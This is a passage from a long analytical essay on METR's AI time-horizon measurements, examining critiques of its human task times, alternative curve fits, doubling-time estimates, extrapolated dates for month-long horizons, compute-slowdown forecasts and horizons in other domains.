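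METR's own appendix contains firmer evidence that the times are too long. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. When METR tried its method on real issues from its own codebase, the engineers who maintained the code worked five to 18 times faster than the outside testers. Part of that gap comes from the engineers' familiarity with the code, which a model starting from a written brief lacks, as the outside testers did.

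METR did not comment on Witkin's article, but its paper addresses this kind of criticism by arguing that the trend would hold even if the absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten. If horizons double every seven months, an error of that size shifts a projected date by only about two years. Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. Very short tasks have a natural minimum time, while specialists might finish the long ones much faster than METR's testers did. The true range of task lengths would then be narrower, and horizons would have grown more slowly.

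If the one-minute times are right but the eight-hour times are five times too long, the range between them covers 6.6 doublings instead of 8.9, and a measured doubling time of seven months becomes about nine and a half. If the eight-hour times are 18 times too long, it becomes about 13 months. These are extreme cases, because they assume no error at the short end. METR's recordings suggest that reading time also inflated the times for tasks of five to 15 minutes, by a factor of between 1.3 and four, which would cancel part of the distortion.

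Witkin's remaining objection is that models may have seen the answers. He estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks in the original suite have public solutions and that nearly two thirds carry some risk of having been seen. Barry tested the effect on TH1.1 by leaving out the 34 of its 228 tasks that he counts as public. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by only 5% to 10%, in either direction. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

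Nearly all of that drop came from the public RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0–50% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Barry thinks the model is simply good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench. The result is therefore strong evidence that a handful of long tasks can move a leading model's horizon by hours, though only weak evidence that answers leaked.

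In Transformer's comment section, Witkin said that the chart should change nobody's views, except those of people who still doubted that AI was improving at software engineering. That goes too far. Witkin has shown that the times in hours are unreliable and that the slope could be biased, but errors in the human times would have to vary greatly with task length to erase the growth from seconds to hours.

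### Other curves and noisy times

Barry's note also tests how much the result depends on the logistic curve. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. A few such failures count heavily against a steep curve, so the fitting program flattens it, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. To show this, Barry changed the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the model's performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

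Barry then tried about a dozen alternatives. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5% to allow for occasional slips. Another used a single steepness for all models. Others replaced the logistic curve with one that levels off more gradually at the ends, or dropped the formula and averaged success rates across tasks of similar length. For recent models, reasonable choices reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the methods, Barry left out one task family at a time and predicted each model's results on it from the rest. Using a single steepness predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate steepness for each model adds more noise than information.

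Errors in the human times push the leading models' horizons upward. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Just as the top scores in an exam include many lucky ones, the tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, and models get too much credit for solving them.

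Barry used two methods to estimate how noise in the task times affects the horizon. Capping every task at eight hours reduced recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. The second method, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the times, records how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. Barry has very little confidence in the size of this correction and says the true reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the noise made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon.

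The following figures all describe the same model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's first estimate, with the penalty on steepness | about 14 h 30 min |
| Penalty removed | 11 h 59 min |
| One steepness for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard curve, adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

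All six lie inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is barely inside. Barry concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis, because it often doubles or halves a horizon. But nearly all the alternatives he tried lower the horizons of the leading models, so the upper end of the interval deserves less weight than the interval's width suggests.

### When equal multiples are unequal

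Barry's alternatives mostly kept the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped it in the October 2026 paper that found the nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. They replaced the standard formula with

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · f(log₂ t)

where p is again the chance of success and t the human time. Each model has its own ability, a, but all models share the steepness b and the function f, which converts human time into difficulty. METR's formula is the special case in which f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let f be a spline, a smooth curve joined together from short pieces, with the one condition that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer.

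They also fitted a fuller model from item response theory. It allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and it accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family and the strong correlation between repeated runs of the same task. If repeated runs were independent, an AI model's attempts at a task would all have the same outcome about 60% of the time. In METR's data this happens 83% of the time, so a sixth run at a task adds much less information than a first run at a new one.

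Nguyen and Fithian tested which method predicts best by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, fitting each method to four of them, and predicting the results in the fifth. They graded the predictions on 12 measures, which combined four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. One of the scores was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Two others tested the 50% and 80% horizons directly. Both of the new methods beat the baseline, the logistic curve with a single steepness, on all 12 measures. The baseline had itself beaten METR's published method on 11 of them.

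Most of the improvement came from six models of roughly the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of them, the new horizon falls outside METR's original 95% interval. The methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models, so the correction mainly changes the middle of the chart.

Equal multiples on the chart can represent unequal gains because of the flat stretch. Under the better-fitting method, a nearly fourfold rise in horizon, from four minutes to 15, barely changes the chance of success on tasks of any length from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The time people take on a task predicts its difficulty well across the suite, but it is little help in judging which of two tasks is harder for AI when one takes people five minutes and the other 20.

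Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores, a, without converting them into time. After they stretched and shifted the scale to match METR's, the scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. METR's original estimates were closer to these scores than to the improved time horizons. This is because METR's formula assumes a straight-line conversion from difficulty to time, so the logarithm of its horizon is an ability score on a different scale. The flat stretch is too short to have much effect on the ability estimate, which draws on every task.

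METR's chart is an excellent record of general ability on its own tasks, but a less exact record of how long those tasks take people. The finding supports the trend, since a score that doesn't use human time units rises along almost the same line. It also weakens the case for reading the vertical axis literally. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and none of their methods uses release dates to estimate ability. They warn that the rise in difficulty with task length might flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours. If it flattened, a small improvement in ability could multiply a model's horizon by a large factor, as happened between two and 30 minutes. They also assume that the tasks represent real work and that METR has measured human times well.

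### Which estimate is more reliable

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis is the most direct test of the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, much less than Witkin expected, because the bootstrap already allowed for large variation between tasks and random errors in many separate times partly cancel.

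Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, had a larger effect, raising the horizons by 28% to 47%. Barry's corrections mostly lower the leading models' horizons, while this one raises them, so it is unclear whether METR's published hours are too high or too low.

METR may have had stronger testers on its harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. Stronger testers would finish faster, so long tasks would look too short compared with easy ones, and METR would have understated the growth. If average testers needed 16 hours for tasks recorded at eight, and the one-minute times were right, a doubling time of seven months would really be about 6.3 months. Witkin proposes a bias in the opposite direction, and the published data are not enough to measure either one.

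The long-run doubling time is still the more reliable of the two estimates. It stayed at 196 days when METR changed a large part of the suite, and it changes little when other curves are fitted or the human times are treated differently. As the earlier calculation with GPT-2 showed, even a large error at one end of a long record has little effect on the doubling time. The effect is much larger in a trend fitted to a single year's models. If horizons double three times in a year, a twofold error at one end turns a doubling time of four months into three months or six. An individual horizon is best read as correct to within a factor of two or so if it falls in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths, and as little more than a lower bound if it falls near the top.

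A reliable slope for the past also doesn't determine the future shape of the trend. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four different growth curves to the TH1.1 results. The curves fit the data about equally well and gave similar values for the years already measured, but they diverged widely afterwards.

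## From a trend line to a date

Getting a date from the chart requires choosing a curve and extending it. Most people choose an exponential, in which the doubling time never changes. METR defends that choice because an exponential fitted the data for models released from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). METR also rejects an S-curve, which eventually levels off. Horizon growth had not slowed, and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

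Ordinary benchmarks did not allow this kind of forecast. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody could predict how AI systems in 2027 or 2035 would score, because benchmarks hard enough to challenge them did not exist. Task length, measured in human time, has no maximum, so a forecaster can choose a length that no test yet includes and calculate when the trend line reaches it.

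### The formula behind the dates

Every simple extrapolation uses the same formula:

date = start + D × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

Here D is the doubling time, and the start is the release date of the model whose horizon the forecaster uses. The threshold is the horizon the forecaster treats as marking an event. The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If the threshold is a working month of 167 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 13.9, or 3.8 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the headline pace in METR's 2025 paper, that takes nearly 27 months, until spring 2028. At 3.6 months per doubling, the pace Faisal reports from METR's November 2026 update, it takes about 14 months, until spring 2027.

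The dates are later if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about one hour and ten minutes, which is 7.2 doublings short of a month. The formula gives spring 2028 at the faster pace and spring 2030 at the slower one.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues provides a newer starting point, GPT-6 Astra, which can finish tasks that take people about 40 hours, or a working week. The table counts from September 2026 for this model. It includes two values for the model's 80% horizon because the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon was about five in the 2025 paper and about ten for Opus 4.6.

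| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | Date if D = 3.6 months | Date if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 50% horizon of 12 h | 3.8 | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |
| Opus 4.6, 80% horizon of 1 h 10 min | 7.2 | spring 2028 | spring 2030 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50% horizon of about 40 h | 2.1 | spring 2027 | late 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 80% horizon of 8 h (assumed) | 4.4 | end of 2027 | spring 2029 |
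| GPT-6 Astra, 80% horizon of 4 h (assumed) | 5.4 | spring 2028 | autumn 2029 |

At the faster pace, the 50% date is spring 2027 whichever model the forecast starts from. At the slower pace, starting from the second model instead of the first makes the date about five months earlier. Each new model moves the date earlier when the assumed doubling time is too long, but not when it is right. The stable date is only weak support for a 3.6-month doubling time, because METR estimated that figure partly from the newest models and changed the task suite between the two models.

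The 80% dates are even less certain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticises such extrapolations and cites a much higher starting point, a best 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. This estimate is reconstructed from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. A one-month horizon would then be only 2.6 doublings away, which gives June 2027 or March 2028. But 26.7 hours is hard to reconcile with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, because success rates would have to fall with task length about four times as steeply as they did in the 2025 paper.

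### Which inputs matter most

An error in the starting horizon shifts the date by a fixed amount, no matter how far away the threshold is. The possible systematic error that ErnestScribbler found, a factor of 2.3, equals 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by a little over four months at the faster pace and a little over eight at the slower one.

The time to reach a threshold is the number of doublings remaining multiplied by the doubling time, so an error in the doubling time matters more for distant thresholds. Using seven months instead of 3.6 adds 13 months to the 50% date extrapolated from Opus 4.6 and two years to the 80% date. Rounding METR's long-run estimate of 196 days (6.4 months) up to seven months delays those dates by about two and four months, respectively.

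The threshold is a judgment about what AI could do at a given horizon, and measurements of past models cannot settle it. Moving it from a working month to a working year of 2,000 hours adds 3.6 doublings, or between 13 and 25 months. In August 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AI research might start to speed up substantially when models could do one-month tasks with 80% reliability. He also predicted that horizons would stop being very meaningful beyond that point. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, suggests that a six-month horizon would probably be enough to roughly double the speed of research inside AI companies.

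Cotra considers a much lower threshold. A one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the exact state of the code after the previous one. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project of several person-years nearly always has to be divided. Most very long projects might then consist of tasks that each take a few weeks. If an extreme version of this is true, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the tasks.

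Cotra doubts that this would fully work. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so the approach might work for a large class of software projects. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would change the scale as well as the threshold.

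GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours around the end of 2026 and six months in January 2028. Forecasters who agree on the data can therefore give dates 13 months apart if they choose different thresholds. Cotra's condition that agents do such tasks "consistently" also requires a success rate above 50%, which would move the 2026 date later.

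### Which years to fit

The doubling time depends heavily on which models METR includes. The table gives METR's estimates from the first two suites, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them, and the newer figure from Faisal. The last column shows when the 50% horizon would reach a month at each pace, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

| Models included | Suite | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
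|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | TH1.0 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6 times | February 2028 |
| since 2023 | TH1.0 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times | October 2027 |
| since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times | June 2027 |
| since 2024 | TH1.0 | 109 days | 10 times | March 2027 |
| since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17 times | January 2027 |
| November 2026 update | TH2 | about 110 days | 10 times | March 2027 |

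Starting the trend line at a later model gives a shorter doubling time. A long record includes years of slower growth, so it will understate the current pace if the pace has changed. A short record reflects the change sooner but contains fewer models. METR's 2025 paper had already noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* says this was based on only six data points. The TH1.1 fit used 11 models that were the best available when they came out.

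A fit that starts in 2023 or 2024 also includes the easy doublings between two and 30 minutes that Fithian found. The speed-up remains when those years are left out. Under TH1.1, the best horizon rose from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 a little over 11 months later, or one doubling every 3.2 months. The 12-hour figure may be too high. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A 35% reduction would put Opus 4.6 at 7.8 hours and the doubling time over the same period at about 3.8 months, which is still much shorter than seven months.

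### Temporary or lasting

Many people attribute the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks repeatedly and rewards the attempts that succeed. It works best on tasks whose results can be checked, such as programming, and METR's suite consists largely of such tasks.

*METR Time Horizons* argues that this source of growth will run out. A company can expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it takes up little of the company's computing power. If it uses 1% of the total, a tenfold increase requires only another 9%. Once it uses half, it can't grow much faster than the company's total computing power. The post predicted that growth would slow during 2026 and return to the seven-month pace in 2027. It also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that recent gains came mainly from inference scaling (letting a model do more computation while it works on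 a task), and notes that Greenblatt disputes this.

Greenblatt had earlier found signs that the faster growth was temporary. By his calculation, the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. But the 2025 results were also consistent with a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth close to the historical average. Greenblatt thought that returns from reinforcement learning might diminish unless companies also improved the pretrained models it builds on, which learn by predicting text.

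The 80% horizon gives this view some support. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw little growth after GPT-4, then a rapid rise with reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. In METR's figures, the 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes for o3 to about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 in less than ten months, doubling every 5.4 months, though the two figures come from different task suites. That is slower than the growth of the 50% horizon but faster than the long-run trend, so it fits the commenter's description only partly. Other commenters, citing METR staff, suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

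Longer tasks may also slow training. A commenter discussing Greenblatt's post asked how horizons could double every two months when the model is learning tasks that take people eight months, since a single attempt might take more than two months. Models usually work several times faster than people, so the problem would arise later than the human times suggest, but a company would still have to wait longer for each reward as tasks got longer.

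The speed-up also seems to extend beyond METR's tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. The index draws on many benchmarks, so *METR Time Horizons* treats this as a sign that METR's choice of coding tasks did not create the speed-up. The index can't show whether the faster growth will last, since a burst of reinforcement learning could have raised scores on many benchmarks at once.

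A lasting change is more likely if AI now speeds up the research that produces better AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's improvement on a benchmark index called AECI has sped up. METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence, and its broader estimate is very uncertain. If METR is right about the cause, each better model helps build the next, and growth might not return to its old rate when reinforcement learning stops expanding.

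The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected had not clearly appeared by autumn 2026. The horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in about seven months, which is 1.7 doublings, or one every four months. The two figures come from different task suites, so the comparison could hide a moderate slowdown, but if the horizon had gone back to doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about 24 hours by September.

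A temporary speedup permanently brings the forecast date forward. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of 3.5-month doublings leave models with horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have given, which is roughly two years of progress at the old pace. If growth had returned to seven-month doublings right after GPT-6 Astra, the 50% horizon would still reach a month in late 2027. The dispute over doubling time matters more for longer thresholds. The horizon would reach a working year in spring 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and at the end of 2029 if it doubled every seven.

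### If computing power grows more slowly

Compute, the amount of calculation used to develop AI, is another reason to expect slower growth. Companies have increased it very quickly by spending more on chips, and *METR Time Horizons* estimates that continuing to do so after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how the horizon would change if compute grew more slowly.

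They assume that the horizon, Y, depends only on effective training compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is the compute a company uses to train a model, and A is the efficiency of its algorithms. Doubling A helps as much as doubling C. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use their own compute, E:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ describes how much additional experiments help, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives A's growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

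If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total compute, the result is simple:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total compute

The term γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1%. The researchers treat both the horizon and compute as having grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which is possible in the equation only if γ is constant too. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

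Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family vary in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in compute. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. It roughly did so over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for all the models and benchmarks explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for models whose mix of size and training data was inefficient. The researchers do not consider the test decisive. The line levelled off somewhat at the top, and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

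The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030 and assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches that length seven years later than the simple trend would give.

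The delay is longer at 80% because more of the doublings fall in the slow period. As a simpler example, suppose the doubling time is seven months until the start of 2028 and 14 months from then on. If the projection starts from Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon has only about half a doubling left at the start of 2028, so the slowdown delays it by about four months. The 80% horizon has nearly four doublings left, so its delay is more than two years.

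The theory assumes that compute, not researchers' work, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. Adding human researchers to the equation changes the result little if their number grows in step with compute. The result would not hold if AI took over the researchers' work and its effective labour grew much faster than compute. METR's findings about Anthropic raise this possibility.

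The recent speed-up is another difficulty. Historically, compute and horizons both grew three- to fourfold a year, but in 2024 and 2025 horizons grew about tenfold a year without a matching rise in compute growth. This suggests, as *METR Time Horizons* argues, that companies can find methods, such as reinforcement learning, that produce larger gains from the same compute. Whitfill and colleagues derived a constant relation between the two growth rates from the 2019–2025 period, but the faster growth began within that period, so the relation may already have been changing.

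Their calculation is still useful for distant thresholds. A one-year horizon, or a one-month horizon at 80% success, could fall well within OpenAI's projected slowdown in 2028. GPT-6 Astra needs only about two more doublings to reach a one-month horizon at 50% success, and even at seven months per doubling, it would get there before the slowdown.

### How earlier extrapolations turned out

Measured horizons have grown faster than the long-run trend of doubling every seven months, which Kwa and colleagues used in the 2025 paper to project a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025, that trend gives about 2.9 hours for February 2026, when METR measured about 12 hours. For September 2026 it gives 5.7 hours, compared with about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

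The old trend would not have reached 40 hours until spring 2028, so the best models were about a year and a half ahead of it. GPT-6 Astra would be on the old trend only if METR had overstated its horizon sevenfold relative to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The estimated human times in TH2 could contain large errors, but ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 would account for less than half of the gap, measured in doublings. The one-month date is still a forecast, but at the current pace models would reach a one-month horizon more than a year before the paper's range begins.

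Starting from a newer model did not make forecasts much more accurate when the assumed doubling time stayed the same. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page with advice for businesses, starts from a horizon of five hours in November 2025 and doubles it every seven months. Its table shows ten hours in June 2026, 40 hours in August 2027 and 160 hours in October 2028. Opus 4.6 passed ten hours four months early, and GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours about 11 months early.

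Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast assumed somewhat faster growth, with the horizon doubling every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5, it put a two-week horizon at 50% reliability around the start of 2028 and a one-month horizon at 80% reliability about four years away. The same pace implies a 50% horizon of about 11 hours for September 2026, less than a third of what METR measured. Greenblatt had lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, partly because progress in 2025 had been slower than he had thought possible.

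On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a forecast of AI time horizons at the end of that year. The best measured model was then Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent pace might have been faster, Cotra chose a higher median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

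The same formula gives the doubling time that each of these numbers implies. The end of 2026 is about 13 months after Opus 4.5's release, so 15 hours corresponds to a doubling time of eight months, 24 hours to 5.7 months and 40 hours to 4.3 months. METR's TH1.0 fit to models since 2024 has a doubling time of 109 days, which would have given about 60 hours, above Cotra's central range.

By 5 March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its horizon. AI agents had also completed some precisely specified projects, including a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could build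 tasks long enough to measure it.

GPT-6 Astra's result was already at the 80th percentile of the January forecast, with more than three months of the year left. The March guess may turn out slightly too high. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach 100 hours in early 2027.

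## How the date changes when progress is measured another way

The dates in the previous section depend on METR's tasks. Researchers have also applied the method to other kinds of work, where growth was usually exponential too, and often about as fast. But the horizons differed so widely that the same threshold can be months away in one field and years away in another.

### The same method on other tasks

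METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) has the broadest comparison. Kwa and Cheng took nine existing benchmarks with public scores for many models and estimated how long the problems take people, running almost no new experiments. Some benchmarks published only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. For those, Kwa and Cheng assumed a steepness of 0.6, the average on METR's tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce the score. On METR's own tasks, the resulting estimates were within a factor of two of those from the full method.

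For science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. METR's tasks fell in the middle of that range. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs through the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. They grew at a similar rate but were about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software, which METR assessed by a different method, improved more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

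If two fields have the same doubling time but one has a horizon 50 times shorter, that field reaches any given threshold log₂(50), or about 5.6, doublings later. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay is about 20 months. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks implies a one-month horizon in spring 2027, so a field with a horizon 50 times shorter would reach one month around the end of 2028. At seven months per doubling, the delay would be more than three years.

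A longer doubling time can delay the date even more. If the time horizon in a field started at 40 hours, the same as GPT-6 Astra's, but doubled every 20 months, it would not reach one month until early 2030.

The 50-fold gap may not last. In 2025 the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, while people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, a specific weakness that could disappear quickly. But models did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure, so clicking may not be the main problem. METR had too few fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields would catch up or stagnate. Physical work could be even further behind. In January 2026 Kwa, writing for METR, put Claude Sonnet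 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

The human completion times in the cross-domain study are less reliable than those in METR's original paper. Kwa estimated some of the contest times from experience taking the exam. The study also covers only work for which benchmarks exist, and benchmark designers may choose subjects where they expect progress soon. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either.

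The date changes even when the tasks come from a field close to METR's. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals, as The Decoder reports in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about three hours, a quarter of its figure on METR's suite. Lyptus limited the model to two million tokens, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

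Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar limit of 2.5 million tokens in its cyber tests and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for tasks at 80% success fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then beat the revised trend. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so a few unusually easy or hard ones could considerably change its estimates of longer horizons.

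### Horizons from estimated times

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems. In one, the solver gets sets of 512 points and has to write a program that recognises which of five shapes some of the points in each set form. The benchmark's author could not afford to time people, so *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses four language models' estimates of how long a median AI researcher would need, without AI help, to reach each of five scores on each problem.

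With those estimates, the horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). That doubling time is close to METR's, but the horizons are about three times METR's for Opus 4.6 and about four times for GPT-5.

The human times are probably too long. The author's separate estimates for three of the problems were three to eight times shorter than the language models'. Adjusting all the times to match shortens the horizons by the same factor and lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months. The horizons then come close to METR's, which the author thinks is probably a coincidence.

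The table extends each trend from Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to a working month of 167 hours.

| Tasks | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML, language models' time estimates | 37.7 h | 4.8 months | December 2026 |
| METR's TH1.1, trend since 2023 | 12 h | 4.3 months | June 2027 |
| WeirdML, adjusted to the author's estimates | about 5 to 13 h | 5.7 months | November 2027 to July 2028 |
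| Hacking tasks (Lyptus) | about 3 h | 5.7 months | November 2028 |

The forecast dates span almost two years, although the forecasts start from the same model and their doubling times differ by less than a month and a half. Most of the spread comes from the starting horizons. On WeirdML, replacing one set of guesses about how long the tasks take humans with another delays the date by 11 to 19 months.

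WeirdML also tests the method's central assumption, that tasks of equal human time are about equally hard for a model. GPT-5's horizon was shorter when the author counted only high scores as success than when low scores were enough. The author suggests that a high score on one problem may take a person as long as a low score on another, because the first needs one brilliant insight and the second needs a lot of routine code. A model has a large advantage on the routine code.

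*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates horizons for a collection of mathematical programming problems and is similarly cautious about them. Replacing METR's logistic curve with an exponential one gives horizons of the same order of magnitude and nearly the same ranking of models. But the horizons depend on which people set the human times and which problems the collection includes, so the paper treats them as summaries of one benchmark.

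### When human time does not predict success

A time horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder for models, and for some kinds of task, length makes little difference. In Kwa and Cheng's study, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If success kept falling at that rate, it would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. This doesn't show that the model can do 1,000 minutes of work, because a longer video doesn't add many steps when a person can skip through it and a question usually concerns only a few moments.

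Kwa and Cheng excluded a benchmark from their main results if, for most models, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. This factor corresponds to a steepness b of 0.25 in the formula used earlier.

The link can also fail within software. SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs, each with a price. OpenAI found that price did not predict whether a model succeeded, even though it should be a reasonable stand-in for an engineer's hours. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that the reason was still unclear. METR recommends reporting the share of the available money a model earns on SWE-Lancer instead of calculating a horizon in dollars.

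*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of work. The researchers started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, and used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They wrote up to two examples of each task and gave each example to five of 41 models. Workers with experience of the job estimated how long the task takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more, meaning that a manager would accept the answer without edits, counted as a success. The study includes 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and more than 60,000 ratings.

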